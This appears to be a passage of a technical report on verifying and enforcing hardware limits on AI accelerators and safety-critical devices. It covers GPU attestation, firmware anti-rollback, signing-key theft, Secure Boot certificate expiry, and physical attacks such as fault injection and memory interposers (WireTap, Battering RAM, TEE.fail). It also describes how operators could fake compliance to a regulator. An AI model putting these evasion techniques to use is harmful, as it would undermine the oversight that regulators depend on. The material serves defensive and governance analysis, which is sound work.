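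The GPU then returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. NVIDIA publishes the reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests, one for each release of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier reads the version numbers in the report, downloads the matching manifests, checks their signatures and compares the measurements. If all the checks succeed, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA's GPUs run CUDA programs, the usual kind of GPU program, only after attestation has succeeded.

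Users can run the verifier themselves or send the evidence to NVIDIA's cloud service, which returns a signed token. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service discloses that the company collects the user's IP address and the GPU's unique identity. When users choose the service, NVIDIA fills most of the RATS roles, because it makes the GPU, vouches for its key, supplies the reference values and judges the result. A regulator who uses the service therefore has to trust NVIDIA at every step. Outsiders can inspect only some of the process, since the GPU's kernel driver module was the only open-source part available to Gu and colleagues. They could not establish which of two processors inside the GPU generates the report, because NVIDIA's patents name one and a company presentation names the other.

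NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists all the fields in the token, which NVIDIA calls claims. They cover whether the nonce matches, whether the certificates and manifests are valid, whether the measurements match, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. None of them mentions a power limit. One of the 64 hashed records could conceivably cover a power limit, but nothing in the list suggests that any does. The configuration table for a benchmark that NVIDIA ran on its B300 GPUs does include a power limit, given as 1100.00 without a unit, presumably watts.

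That benchmark also indicates how much confidential computing reduces performance. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance with the feature on, but its own results for one large language model show throughput falling by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. Attestation itself doesn't delay individual requests, because it usually happens only once, at start-up.

A GPU's attestation report does not cover most of the server. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported being surprised that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver. A reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly. The processor's own attestation has to cover the driver. In the arrangement Intel documents,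 the processor and the GPU therefore have separate verifiers, run by Intel and NVIDIA respectively.

Other parts need their own reports. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (version 5.0, March 2026) covers several network cards and the switch chip that connects GPUs. These parts use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard way for one component to request certificates and measurements from another. RATS allows one "lead attester" to collect the reports from all the parts and send them together. If the power limit is in the BMC, the regulator needs a report that covers the BMC's firmware and settings.

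### From a valid quote to a working limit

NVIDIA describes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". Those last words go further than a quote can. To infer from a valid quote that a safety function is working, the regulator needs five premises:

1. Only the device in question can use the signing key.
2. The measurements cover the safety function, including its settings.
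3. The reference values belong to a good version.
4. Nothing has changed since the device took the measurements.
5. The function does its job when it runs as designed.

A copied key would make the first premise false. The data-centre company could then have any computer sign a quote that describes the approved firmware, while the real server ran something else. Someone might extract the key from the chip by physical attack, and Nertney and Mandakolathur state that NVIDIA's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A key can also leak before the device is sold. Some manufacturers generate keys outside the device and copy them in. Birkholz and colleagues point out that these manufacturers have to protect the factory equipment and every path the key takes. If two machines answered with the same key, that would prove the key had been copied, but a careful cheater would let only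 one of them answer.

An engineer can easily test whether the measurements cover the function by changing the power limit, restarting the server if necessary, and requesting another quote. If the measurements are the same, they do not cover the limit. The forum user's modified driver was an accidental test of this. Some changes, such as a cut wire between a robot's stop button and its motors, do not affect any firmware measurement. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates a partial solution for hardware with a prototype in which the vendor stores a signed description of a computer's components in the machine, and the buyer compares it with the components actually present. This can reveal a swapped part, but not a cut wire or a worn-out part.

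Reference values can be authentic and still belong to a bad version. NVIDIA's manifests are specific to each release, and an IETF wiki page shows that its service also offers them for older releases. A match therefore means that the GPU is running a version NVIDIA published, but that version might have a known flaw, as did the signed boot loader that BlackLotus used. When someone finds a serious flaw in an accepted version, the verifier can remove that version from its list. For a safety function, the verifier also has to know that the version contains the function. A hash doesn't show this, so someone has to have examined the code.

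Most measurements happen at start-up, so attestation can miss later changes. The start-up record stays the same if an attacker exploits a bug in running firmware or an administrator raises the power limit through the normal settings interface. Requesting evidence again with a new nonce doesn't necessarily help, since the device may only put a new signature on the old measurements. The device has to measure again. Diamond and colleagues recommend repeating integrity checks while a computer is in use, which shortens the time a change can go unnoticed but can't eliminate it. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a device's state may change immediately after it produces the evidence.

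The last premise concerns engineering more than security. A power limit can have a bug or rely on a badly calibrated sensor, and a robot's brake can wear out. In each case the device would still pass attestation, because its firmware is exactly what the vendor released. Only a test of the function itself can show the fault. The regulator could give the server a heavy load and read an independent power meter, or press the robot's stop button and time how long it takes to halt.

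If the regulator is 95% sure of each of the five premises and the possible failures are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the failures are not independent, the chance could be anywhere between 75% and 95%. Better cryptography would raise only the probability of the first premise, so for a safety function the money may be better spent on measuring the settings and testing the function. Attestation is still useful. A quote that fails verification is good evidence that something needs attention, and to fake a passing one, a dishonest operator has to defeat at least one of the premises instead of just giving a false answer.

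### Devices that do not answer

A server can accurately report that it has bad firmware and keep running it, because attestation cannot repair the server or switch it off. Xu and colleagues distinguish attestation, which lets a remote server identify the software on a device, from the stronger ability to dictate what the device runs. A hostile device can also refuse to reply, which looks the same to the verifier as a broken network cable.

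The relying party can still penalize a device that does not attest by withholding something it needs. RATS assumes that a device is noncompliant until an acceptable result arrives, and several of its examples work this way. A manufacturer might release the key to an encrypted AI model only after the device passes, and a network might refuse to connect a laptop that has not passed. Industrial equipment could accept commands only from controllers that have attested. A robot arm with this rule would ignore commands from a compromised controller, although attestation cannot repair the controller.

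The relying party must withhold something the device needs and can't get elsewhere. A customer who rents a server can withhold the key to its own model. The regulator has no such leverage over a data-centre company that runs its own models on its own servers, unless the law or the hardware provides some. Proposals for AI treaties face the same problem, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

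A server that receives a model's key at start-up and keeps it can continue running the model without answering later attestation requests. The relying party could issue permissions that expire every hour, so a server that stopped answering would soon have to stop work. But an hour's network failure would then stop compliant servers too, and an attacker who could block the verifier could shut down a whole data centre. For a robot or a pump, the designer must also ensure that losing permission leads to a safe state. A robot that freezes while holding a heavy load over someone may be more dangerous than one that finishes the movement.

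Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh, favourable attestation results. This works against malware that tries to keep a device from restarting, because the malware cannot produce the results itself. But the reboot only helps if the device has good firmware to start.

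## Firmware updates, rollback and the replacement of keys

Researchers and attackers keep finding flaws in firmware after the device has left the factory, and vendors fix those flaws with updates. But an update can also remove a safety function, and a device that checks only the signature will accept that update if the vendor signed it.

### The vendor's signature and the owner's permission

The NIST draft by Regenscheid allows a device to install only updates that are both authentic, which usually means signed by the manufacturer, and authorised, usually by the owner. Authorisation can take several forms, such as a user running the vendor's update program or an administrator sending the update to a whole fleet over the network.

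Suppose the vendor of an accelerator server finds that a power connector overheats, and issues firmware that lowers the power limit by a fifth. The data-centre company doesn't want to lose output, so it withholds permission for the update, and its servers keep running with a connector that may catch fire. The same right of refusal would protect the company from an update that added a licence fee. Both updates would have valid signatures, so deciding whether a refusal is reasonable requires knowing what the update does.

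In practice, most devices treat an administrator's password as the owner's permission, so a thief who has the password can give that permission too. NIST's earlier guidelines for PC start-up firmware described a stronger method called countersigning, in which the owner adds a second signature to the vendor's and the device checks both. In an interview included in Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193*, from before the draft came out, Regenscheid said he knew of no major manufacturer that shipped countersigning. Owners would have needed a way to install their own key, tools to sign with it and a safe place to keep it. Caliptra's joint signatures now offer chip makers a similar arrangement.

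Conversely, an owner may want a repair that the vendor will not sign. For example, the owner's engineer may fix a bug in a pump controller's watchdog timer after the maker has stopped supporting the controller. Even if the owner authorises the repair, the controller rejects it because it lacks the vendor's signature. Regenscheid's draft allows a trusted third party to sign updates, so a vendor that leaves the market could appoint a successor. The draft also allows a physically present person to install updates without a signature, so the owner could install the repair that way if the device supports it.

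Even a signed and authorized update can change a limit by accident. New firmware has to work with settings that an older version saved, and Regenscheid advises that it keep them usable, convert them or at least reset them to their defaults. If the company had set a limit of 800 watts on a server whose default is 1,000, a reset would raise the limit by 200 watts without anyone choosing to. The operator should therefore read the limit back after every update.

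### Old firmware with a valid signature

A signature on firmware normally stays valid for as long as the device trusts the key that signed it. If version 2 of a robot's firmware has a flaw that lets attackers in over the network, version 3 can fix it, but the signature on version 2 is still valid. An attacker who can start an update can reinstall version 2 and use the flaw. Publishing version 3 may also help attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the two versions.

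Regenscheid's draft requires update mechanisms to be able to prevent an unauthorised return to a version with a known weakness. The earlier PC guidelines only recommended this. The usual method is anti-rollback, which compares the version number *v* of the new firmware with a minimum *c* stored in the device. The device accepts the firmware only if

the signature verifies and *v* ≥ *c*

and then sets *c* to the larger of *c* and *v*. The version number has to be in the signed part of the file, or an attacker could simply edit it.

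Designers often store *c* in fuses, where the number of blown fuses gives the minimum version, so the minimum can only go up. A chip with 32 fuses lets the vendor raise the minimum only 32 times. Vendors can make the fuses last by giving firmware a separate security version, which they increase only when they fix a serious flaw. The alternative is a counter in protected storage that only trusted code can write. It doesn't run out as quickly, but an attacker who takes over that code may be able to lower it. If the counter is in ordinary flash, someone with physical access could also copy the flash before an update and restore the old contents afterwards.

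A single counter suits a device whose vendor numbers all its firmware in one sequence. PCs and servers accept boot loaders from many publishers with unrelated version numbers, so UEFI also uses a list of forbidden signatures and certificates. Someone has to add each bad file, or the certificate used to sign it, to that list. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026) reports that secure boot was still accepting 11 flawed versions of shim, a small boot loader that many Linux systems use, and its headline dates the problem to 2013.

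### When version 3 is faulty

Anti-rollback is based on the assumption that newer firmware is better. Suppose version 3 closes the robot's network flaw but applies the brakes half a second late. At two metres per second, the robot travels an extra metre before it starts to slow down. Version 2 braked on time, but the robot cannot reinstall it because it has already raised its minimum version to 3.

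| Version offered | Minimum before | Result | Minimum after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Accepted | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | Refused | 3 |
| 4 (version 2's code, signed again) | 3 | Accepted | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | Refused | 4 |

The vendor can take version 2's code, number it 4 and sign it. This is quick because the code is already written and tested, but it brings back the network flaw in a file that every robot of the model will accept, including robots whose owners would rather keep version 3. The vendor could add the network fix to the old code first, but writing and testing it would take time, and either way the owner depends on the vendor to act.

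Someone at the machine can roll back the firmware without the vendor's help if the maker built in a way to do it. Regenscheid's draft suggests physical presence as a condition for returning to an earlier version. If the minimum version is stored in fuses, it stays at 3 after the rollback, so the start-up code also needs an exception that lets version 2 run. At twenty minutes per robot, rolling back a fleet of 500 takes nearly 170 hours of work. Unattended remote devices would take far longer because of the travel. Anyone else who can reach the machine can also use the exception to restore the vulnerable version.

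Replacing the robot's controller is the last resort. A spare from the storeroom may still have version 2 and a minimum allowed version of 2. If so, it will brake on time but have the network flaw. It is probably best to take this robot out of service until the vendor signs version 4, and then keep it off the network until a version without either fault is ready. The late brake can injure someone on any working day, whereas the network flaw is dangerous only if an attacker can reach the robot. Operators would have less freedom to take these steps with a server that has to stay online.

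A designer can make the problem rarer by raising the minimum version only after the new version has run well for a trial period. The robot could return to version 2 during the trial, but an attacker could also put it back on that version. A fault that appears only in cold weather might not show up until the trial was over.

Anti-rollback protection can disable a device, as it has with some phones. In 2018, some owners of Xiaomi's Redmi Note 5 Pro installed an older version of the company's software, and their phones would no longer start. A warning Google issued in August 2022 is more relevant to devices that keep a spare copy of their firmware. Android 13 raised the minimum boot loader version on the Pixel 6 and two related models, which hold two copies of their system software, but the update replaced only one copy. Google warned that if a phone later failed to start from the new copy,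 it would try the old one, reject its boot loader and be unable to start at all. Google advised people who installed the software by hand to update the boot loader in the second copy too.

A remote device with a second flash chip could fail in the same way. Its designer should make sure that the spare copy is recent enough before the device raises the minimum version it accepts. Leaving out anti-rollback would keep the old spare usable, but Regenscheid warns that if recovery restores the version the attacker has just defeated, the attack and the recovery can repeat indefinitely.

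Rollback is also harder on accelerator servers because each one contains many separately updated components. When a company tries to undo a bad release, the BMC may accept the older firmware while the GPUs reject it. The server would then run a combination of versions that the vendor may never have tested.

Attestation can discourage the use of old firmware in a way that is easier to reverse than blowing a fuse. A verifier that has removed version 2 from its list of accepted firmware can restore it within minutes if version 3 turns out to be worse, whereas a blown fuse is permanent. But the list does not stop an attacker from running version 2 on a stolen robot.

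### When someone steals the signing key

Anti-rollback does not protect against a thief who has the vendor's private key, and it can make the damage worse. The thief can sign hostile firmware and number it 1,000. A device that installs it may raise its minimum accepted version to 1,000 and refuse the vendor's genuine version 4. If the minimum is stored in fuses, the device could use them all up at once.

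To recover, the vendor has to revoke the stolen key, which means making devices stop trusting it. Web browsers can look up revoked certificates online, but Regenscheid said in the interview that this is impractical for start-up firmware, which may have no network connection. A list of revoked keys would have to be delivered to the device and stored safely there. The NIST team decided it was best to put a new public key in the next firmware update. Regenscheid considered theft less likely than with browsers, because browsers trust a couple of hundred certificate authorities, while PC start-up firmware probably trusts one key for its updates, which only the manufacturer should hold. PKfail involved a different kind of key, but it showed that manufacturers do not always protect keys so carefully.

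Replacing a stolen signing key through an update leads to a race. Devices still trust the stolen key, so the vendor and the thief can each use it to sign an update that installs a new key, and whoever reaches a device first can lock the other out. A hierarchy of keys avoids this. The vendor keeps a master key offline and uses it only to approve or revoke the working keys that sign firmware, so a thief who takes a working key can't change which keys the device trusts. Regenscheid's draft mentions hierarchies as the complex option and replacement through an update as the simpler one.

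The draft also notes a trade-off in the key store, where a device keeps the public keys it trusts. A vendor that can update the store can recover from the theft of a signing key, but an attacker who manages to write to the store can add a key and sign anything. Making the store fixed prevents that attack but leaves a stolen key valid for the life of the device. The draft encourages makers who choose a fixed store to design devices that can withstand disclosure of the signing key.

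Fixing several keys at the factory is a reasonable compromise. A chip might hold the hashes of four public keys, each with a fuse that revokes it. The vendor can then replace a stolen key three times, provided it stores the private keys in different places. An attacker cannot add a fifth key, but neither can the vendor, even after a fourth theft. An attacker who controls the revocation fuses could still disable the device by blowing all four, so the hardware should block revocation of the last key.

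Even without an attacker, a power failure during a change to the key store may leave the device with no valid key and no way to accept another update. The draft therefore requires the part that verifies updates to stay usable after such a failure, or to be recoverable at the next restart.

### The 2026 certificate expiry

In 2026, Microsoft and the PC manufacturers had to replace keys on a very large number of machines because certificates were about to expire, although nobody had stolen the keys. All Windows devices since the introduction of secure boot had carried the same set of Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011 (Microsoft, 2025).

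UEFI secure boot arranges its keys in a hierarchy. The hardware maker usually owns the platform key, which controls the key enrolment keys (KEKs). Anyone with a KEK can change the list of allowed signers and the list of forbidden ones. The expired certificates had these jobs:

| 2011 certificate | Expired in 2026 | What it signs | 2023 replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the two lists | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA |
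| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Other companies' boot loaders, and start-up firmware on add-in cards | Microsoft UEFI CA and Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA |

The certificate in the second row affects accelerator servers most directly. Many run Linux, whose boot loaders come under "other companies", and according to Regenscheid's draft, a GPU may carry start-up firmware that the host processor runs. Microsoft split this certificate in two so that a machine can trust the firmware on its cards without trusting every boot loader that Microsoft has signed for others.

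Most home users and many businesses received the new certificates through the monthly Windows updates, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026). Microsoft advised organisations to plan and test the change themselves on servers and embedded devices. Windows first adds the 2023 certificates to the machine's firmware, then installs a boot loader signed under them. The machine stops trusting the 2011 certificates only later.

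Some machines could not complete even the first stage:

- Some needed a firmware update from the manufacturer beforehand. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) warns that manufacturers may provide one only for devices they still support.
- On others, the firmware could not accept the new certificates or could not retain them, as Notebookcheck reported.
- Versions of Windows that no longer receive updates got no certificates, unless the owner had enrolled in Microsoft's extended support programme.
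- If secure boot was off, the update deliberately stopped with an error, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft reveals what happens to Windows 11 PCs* (2026). Windows skipped PCs too old to have secure boot at all.

TweakTown's *Microsoft is refreshing Secure Boot certificates* quotes Microsoft as describing the machines that needed help from another company as a "fraction of devices", but even a small fraction of all Windows machines would be a great many. In spring 2026, Windows added indicators that show whether a machine has the new certificates, including a state for machines that cannot be serviced. Help Net Security's *Windows Security app gets Secure Boot certificate status indicators* (2026) reports that the indicators are off by default on Windows Server and on computers that organisations manage. An administrator who sees a red warning can turn the badge green by choosing "I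 accept the risks, don't remind me".

Machines still started after the old certificates expired. Microsoft had predicted this, and Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* described the same outcome after the October date. Start-up firmware generally ignores expiry dates, partly because it can't rely on the computer's clock. Machines without the new certificates still receive ordinary Windows updates, but they no longer receive new boot loaders or additions to the list of forbidden signers, so each newly discovered flaw in a signed boot loader leaves them more exposed.

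For the same reason, expiry did not protect anyone from old boot loaders. In early 2026, the security company Kaspersky found BlackX, a modernised version of the BlackLotus malware that uses the same flaw, on the computers of diplomatic organisations in Central Asia. IlSoftware.it's *Windows aggiornato ma ancora vulnerabile* describes it as a rollback attack, because the attackers put an older signed boot loader on a machine that already has the corrected one. They needed administrator rights first. Kaspersky said in a statement carried by CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» обнаружила кибератаки на диппредставительства в Центральной Азии* (2026) that its own product blocked the attack before the spyware started.

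Every affected computer had all its Windows updates, according to Kaspersky. Microsoft had offered a way to revoke the 2011 certificate that covers the old boot loaders since 2024, but administrators had to do this by hand and few did. Infobae's *Un software espía infectó equipos con Windows que tenían todas las actualizaciones* (2026) reports that machines keep trusting the certificate after it expires until someone adds it to the forbidden list, and that Microsoft has given no date for adding it automatically.

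Microsoft has good reason to be careful, because a computer may not start if an administrator revokes the old certificate before the new one is in place. The robot's maker would face the same choice on a smaller scale. Revoking the old key early could disable robots that missed an update, while revoking it late leaves the others open to firmware with a known flaw. The maker can reduce the risk by revoking the old key only on robots that have provided evidence that they booted with the new one.

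The update service also depends on certificates. Microsoft warns in *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) that some of the certificates computers use to recognise its update servers will expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Most devices will get replacements through their monthly updates, but on some versions of Windows an administrator will need to act. A device that misses the change may be unable to connect to the update service to download the replacements.

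## Physical tamper resistance

Secure boot, attestation and anti-rollback all assume that the chip works as designed. The fuses must keep their values, the private keys must stay inside the chip, and the signature check must run to completion. Someone with physical access to the device can attack each of these directly. A thief may have to work quickly, but the owner of a robot or server can spend months on an attack and ruin a few spare devices while practicing.

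### Seals, resin and wire mesh

Tamper evidence, such as a numbered seal across a server's lid, shows that someone has opened a device. It doesn't slow anyone down, and it is useless unless an inspector checks it.

Tamper resistance makes a device hard to open. A robot maker can cast the control board in hard resin, a technique called potting. An attacker then needs hours to reach the chips and may tear them off the board in the process. But if the attacker gets through without damaging the board, it works as before.

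Tamper response is triggered when someone tries to open the device. In a common design, a mesh of fine conductors surrounds the board, and a small circuit continuously measures the mesh. If a drill cuts the mesh, the measurement changes and the circuit erases the cryptographic keys before the drill reaches them. The circuit needs a battery to keep working while the device is unplugged.

The choice between tamper evidence and tamper response depends on what the owner has promised. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that tamper evidence is enough for checking what accelerators did in the past, because a company that wants to hide its cheating won't risk broken seals on thousands of machines. A promise about future use needs tamper response, because a company that has decided to break the agreement openly doesn't care about broken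 seals.

The usual scale for physical tamper resistance is FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (the chips and devices that hold keys). Each of its four levels adds requirements to the one below.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | An opaque case or coating, and seals or pick-resistant locks that make tampering visible |
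| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard potting, with circuits that erase unencrypted keys when someone opens a cover. Vents must block probes. The module needs sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage, or tests showing that these do not expose its keys |
| 4 | A detection envelope around the whole module that erases the keys if someone breaks in from any side, mandatory temperature and voltage sensors, and protection against induced faults |

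The levels rate how well a module protects its keys. A Level 4 module erases its secrets when it detects drilling, but this keeps a power limit in force only if the server cannot run without those secrets. The certificate also does not cover wires that leave the module.

### Ways into a chip

In a probing attack, the attacker reads signals or stored bits directly from the circuit, using fine needles or instruments that use lasers or ion beams. Potting and meshes keep these tools away from the circuit. A physically unclonable function (PUF) removes the need to store a key. When the chip needs the key, it derives it from tiny manufacturing differences in its own circuits, such as the values its memory cells settle to at power-up, so scanning the unpowered chip does not reveal the key. But as Petrie and Aarne point out, the key still passes through wires and registers while the chip uses it,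 and a probe could read it there.

Fault injection disturbs a chip at a chosen moment, for example with a dip in the supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light. The chip may then skip an instruction. If that instruction determines whether a signature is valid, the chip may start unsigned firmware even though no one has broken the signature algorithm. Designers respond with sensors for voltage, light and temperature, and with code that repeats important checks at irregular intervals.

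The computer maker Raspberry Pi publicly tested such defences on its RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar and has secure boot and built-in glitch detectors. In August 2024 it offered $10,000, which it later doubled, to anyone who could extract a secret from the chip's write-once memory. In January 2025 the company announced four winners and paid each the full prize. Two disturbed the chip's supply voltage and one used a laser. The fourth, a team from the security company IOActive, read the stored bits with a focused ion beam, an instrument found in semiconductor laboratories. A fifth attack, which Raspberry Pi commissioned, used electromagnetic pulses.

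All five attackers needed physical access to the chip. Raspberry Pi released a revised version in 2025 with fixes for the glitching attacks, but better start-up code doesn't prevent an attacker from reading stored bits with an ion beam. The challenge concerned one cheap chip with unusually open documentation, so its results are weak evidence of how long an accelerator would resist attack. They do show that a chip with secure boot and glitch sensors can still be broken by several unrelated methods within months.

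A side-channel attack relies only on measurements, such as those of a chip's power use, timing and radio emissions. These vary with the data the chip processes, so an attacker with enough measurements may be able to work out a key. To prevent this, designers can make operations take the same time whatever the data, or mix in random numbers to mask the pattern. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that the GPU turns off its performance counters in confidential mode because they could reveal what a program is doing.

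An attacker can also read data left in memory after a reset, especially if the memory has been cooled. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a 2024 survey, lists this "cold boot" attack among the threats to GPUs. According to Nertney, the H100 blocks access to its memory after a mode change until it has wiped the contents.

The last class of attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between two components and reads or alters the traffic on the wires that join them. The attacker doesn't have to open a chip. Designers can encrypt the traffic and add a code that reveals any change to it, but how well this protects the traffic depends heavily on the details of the encryption.

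### Three attacks on server memory

In 2025, two groups of researchers published three interposer attacks on the encrypted memory that confidential computing relies on. In all three, the interposer sat between a memory module and its slot. The targets were Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. Its second-hand parts cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which used an interposer that cost less than 50 euros. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues,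 2026) describes how the WireTap group extended its work to DDR5, the newer type of server memory.

| Attack | Target | Equipment | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | The server's attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Access to protected memory, including reading and writing under SGX |
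| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

The low cost of the equipment surprised people more than the idea behind the attack. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, and companies that relied on confidential computing had argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry out such an attack. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records electrical signals. KU Leuven's researchers warn that maintenance staff or a government could carry out their attack without leaving a trace.

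*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the attacks to a shared root cause, the way the processors encrypt memory. The encrypted bytes depend only on the key, the address and the data, so a program that writes the same data to the same address twice puts the same bytes on the wires both times. An observer can see when a value repeats without decrypting anything, and with WireTap and TEE.fail that was enough to recover keys. Battering RAM is an active attack that makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so that data from one is valid at the other.

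Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this attack because it varied the encryption with every write. Intel gave up that protection on servers so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the encryption hardware in existing processors.

### A genuine GPU in the wrong room

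The processor and the GPU in an accelerator server attest separately. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that checks both before trusting the combined system.

Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to sign a false quote for the processor. They then presented a report from a genuine NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. Both the quote and the report passed, even though the researchers' programs ran without protection. They demonstrated this on two applications, including a chat interface for a language model.

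The attack did not require extracting a key from the GPU. NVIDIA's design may well have resisted the same interposer, since the H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU, with no slot between them. Nertney also explains that the GPU encrypts each message on its external connections differently, so repeated data doesn't produce repeated bytes. The weak point was the link between the GPU's evidence and the processor's. The GPU's report correctly described some GPU, but the verifier had only the processor's evidence to show which machine that GPU was in.

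A data-centre company could use the same trick on a regulator by keeping one compliant GPU to answer requests and running whatever it liked on the others.

### "Out of scope"

Intel replied to the first two attacks that it had never claimed its memory encryption would stop someone with physical access, and cited its own 2021 publication. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged after the third attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also places physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP and rules out mitigations. Intel did point to an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors that gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

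NVIDIA's position is less clear. In a 2023 paper, Nertney sets the goal that "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code", and excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. An interposer board that a hobbyist can solder is hard to call sophisticated, so the goal seems to cover it. But in the same paper Nertney leaves protection of the host's memory to the processor vendors, who exclude interposers of any kind.

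The vendors' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts the company's guards, but it doesn't help someone who wants protection from the operator. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use confidential computing for that protection, and a regulator who checks a power limit needs it too.

Most of the proposed remedies return to relying on physical security at the site. Some services now check that a processor is in a known data centre, or accept only processors on a list of machines in secure places. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic and proposes that organisations vouch for their machines. That works for outsiders who trust the organisation, but a regulator that suspects the data-centre company needs its own inspectors, cameras and seals in the building.

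*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a hardware defence in which the processor and the memory module share a secret key and use it to protect the codes that reveal altered data. The module would need new security logic and a way to prove its identity. The design is also meant to withstand an attacker who taps the components on the module or substitutes a malicious one. But detecting altered data would not by itself stop someone who only reads the traffic, as in the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks.

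### Cost per device

People often ask whether a device can be broken. For a fleet, the more useful figure is the cost of breaking all of it, which is roughly

total cost = *F* + *nc*

where *F* is the one-off cost of developing the attack, *n* is the number of devices and *c* is the cost of repeating it on each one.

Suppose a company has 10,000 devices, each with its own key, and extracting a key costs $5,000. Ignoring the development cost, breaking them all costs $50 million. If the devices instead share one key, in a chip so well protected that extracting it costs $500,000, the whole fleet is 100 times cheaper to break, because that key opens every device. The shared key is the better choice only for a fleet of fewer than 100 devices.

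Individual keys also change who has a reason to attack. If removing a power limit earns the owner an extra $3,000 per device, but extracting each device's key costs $5,000, the owner loses money. A government that wants the computing power for its own reasons might still pay the $50 million.

Individual keys give this protection only if the verifier knows which key belongs to which machine. Every Intel server has its own attestation key, but Chuang and colleagues could use one stolen key to sign evidence for any processor. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel key is therefore no better protected than if its whole fleet shared one. If the verifier keeps a list that pairs each key with a machine, the attacker has to repeat the extraction for each machine. At WireTap's 45 minutes per key, 10,000 servers would take 7,500 hours, or about a month for a team of fifty. That is affordable, but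 it requires opening every server, which is hard to hide from inspectors.

### The flexHEG enclosure

The most ambitious proposal for AI hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary processor that can enforce rules on the chip's use. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets, including the key it uses to sign its claims. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing a large number of tiny fuses on it. The detection circuits would be separate from the auxiliary processor so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely.

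The proposal calls for enclosures that resist "even highly-motivated nation states", but there is little evidence that enclosures can do this. Companies have built strong enclosures for small cryptographic processors, and Petrie and Aarne count four products from IBM and Private Machines with the top FIPS 140 rating. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although someone did break an older IBM model. Their makers publish little about the defences, so outsiders cannot judge how much of this record is due to good design rather than a lack of determined attackers.

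Other parts have had less testing. One prototype detects intrusion by sending radio waves through the enclosure and watching for changes in the response, but its published tests used only metallic probes. An enclosure whose walls act as a physical unclonable function (PUF) could work without a battery, since damage to the wall would destroy the key. But reading the PUF may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

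The full enclosure for an accelerator was still a proposal when the two reports came out in April 2025. Removing heat may be the hardest problem. NVIDIA's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through an enclosure that no tool can penetrate. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through metallised foam that blocks any straight path, or passing the heat from a sealed liquid loop to a second loop outside. To disable the chip, they consider capacitors that deliver a destructive voltage, fuses built into the chip, and nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. Capacitors are the easiest to add to existing accelerators. The built-in fuses need the chip designer's cooperation, and Petrie and Aarne call nanothermite more experimental.

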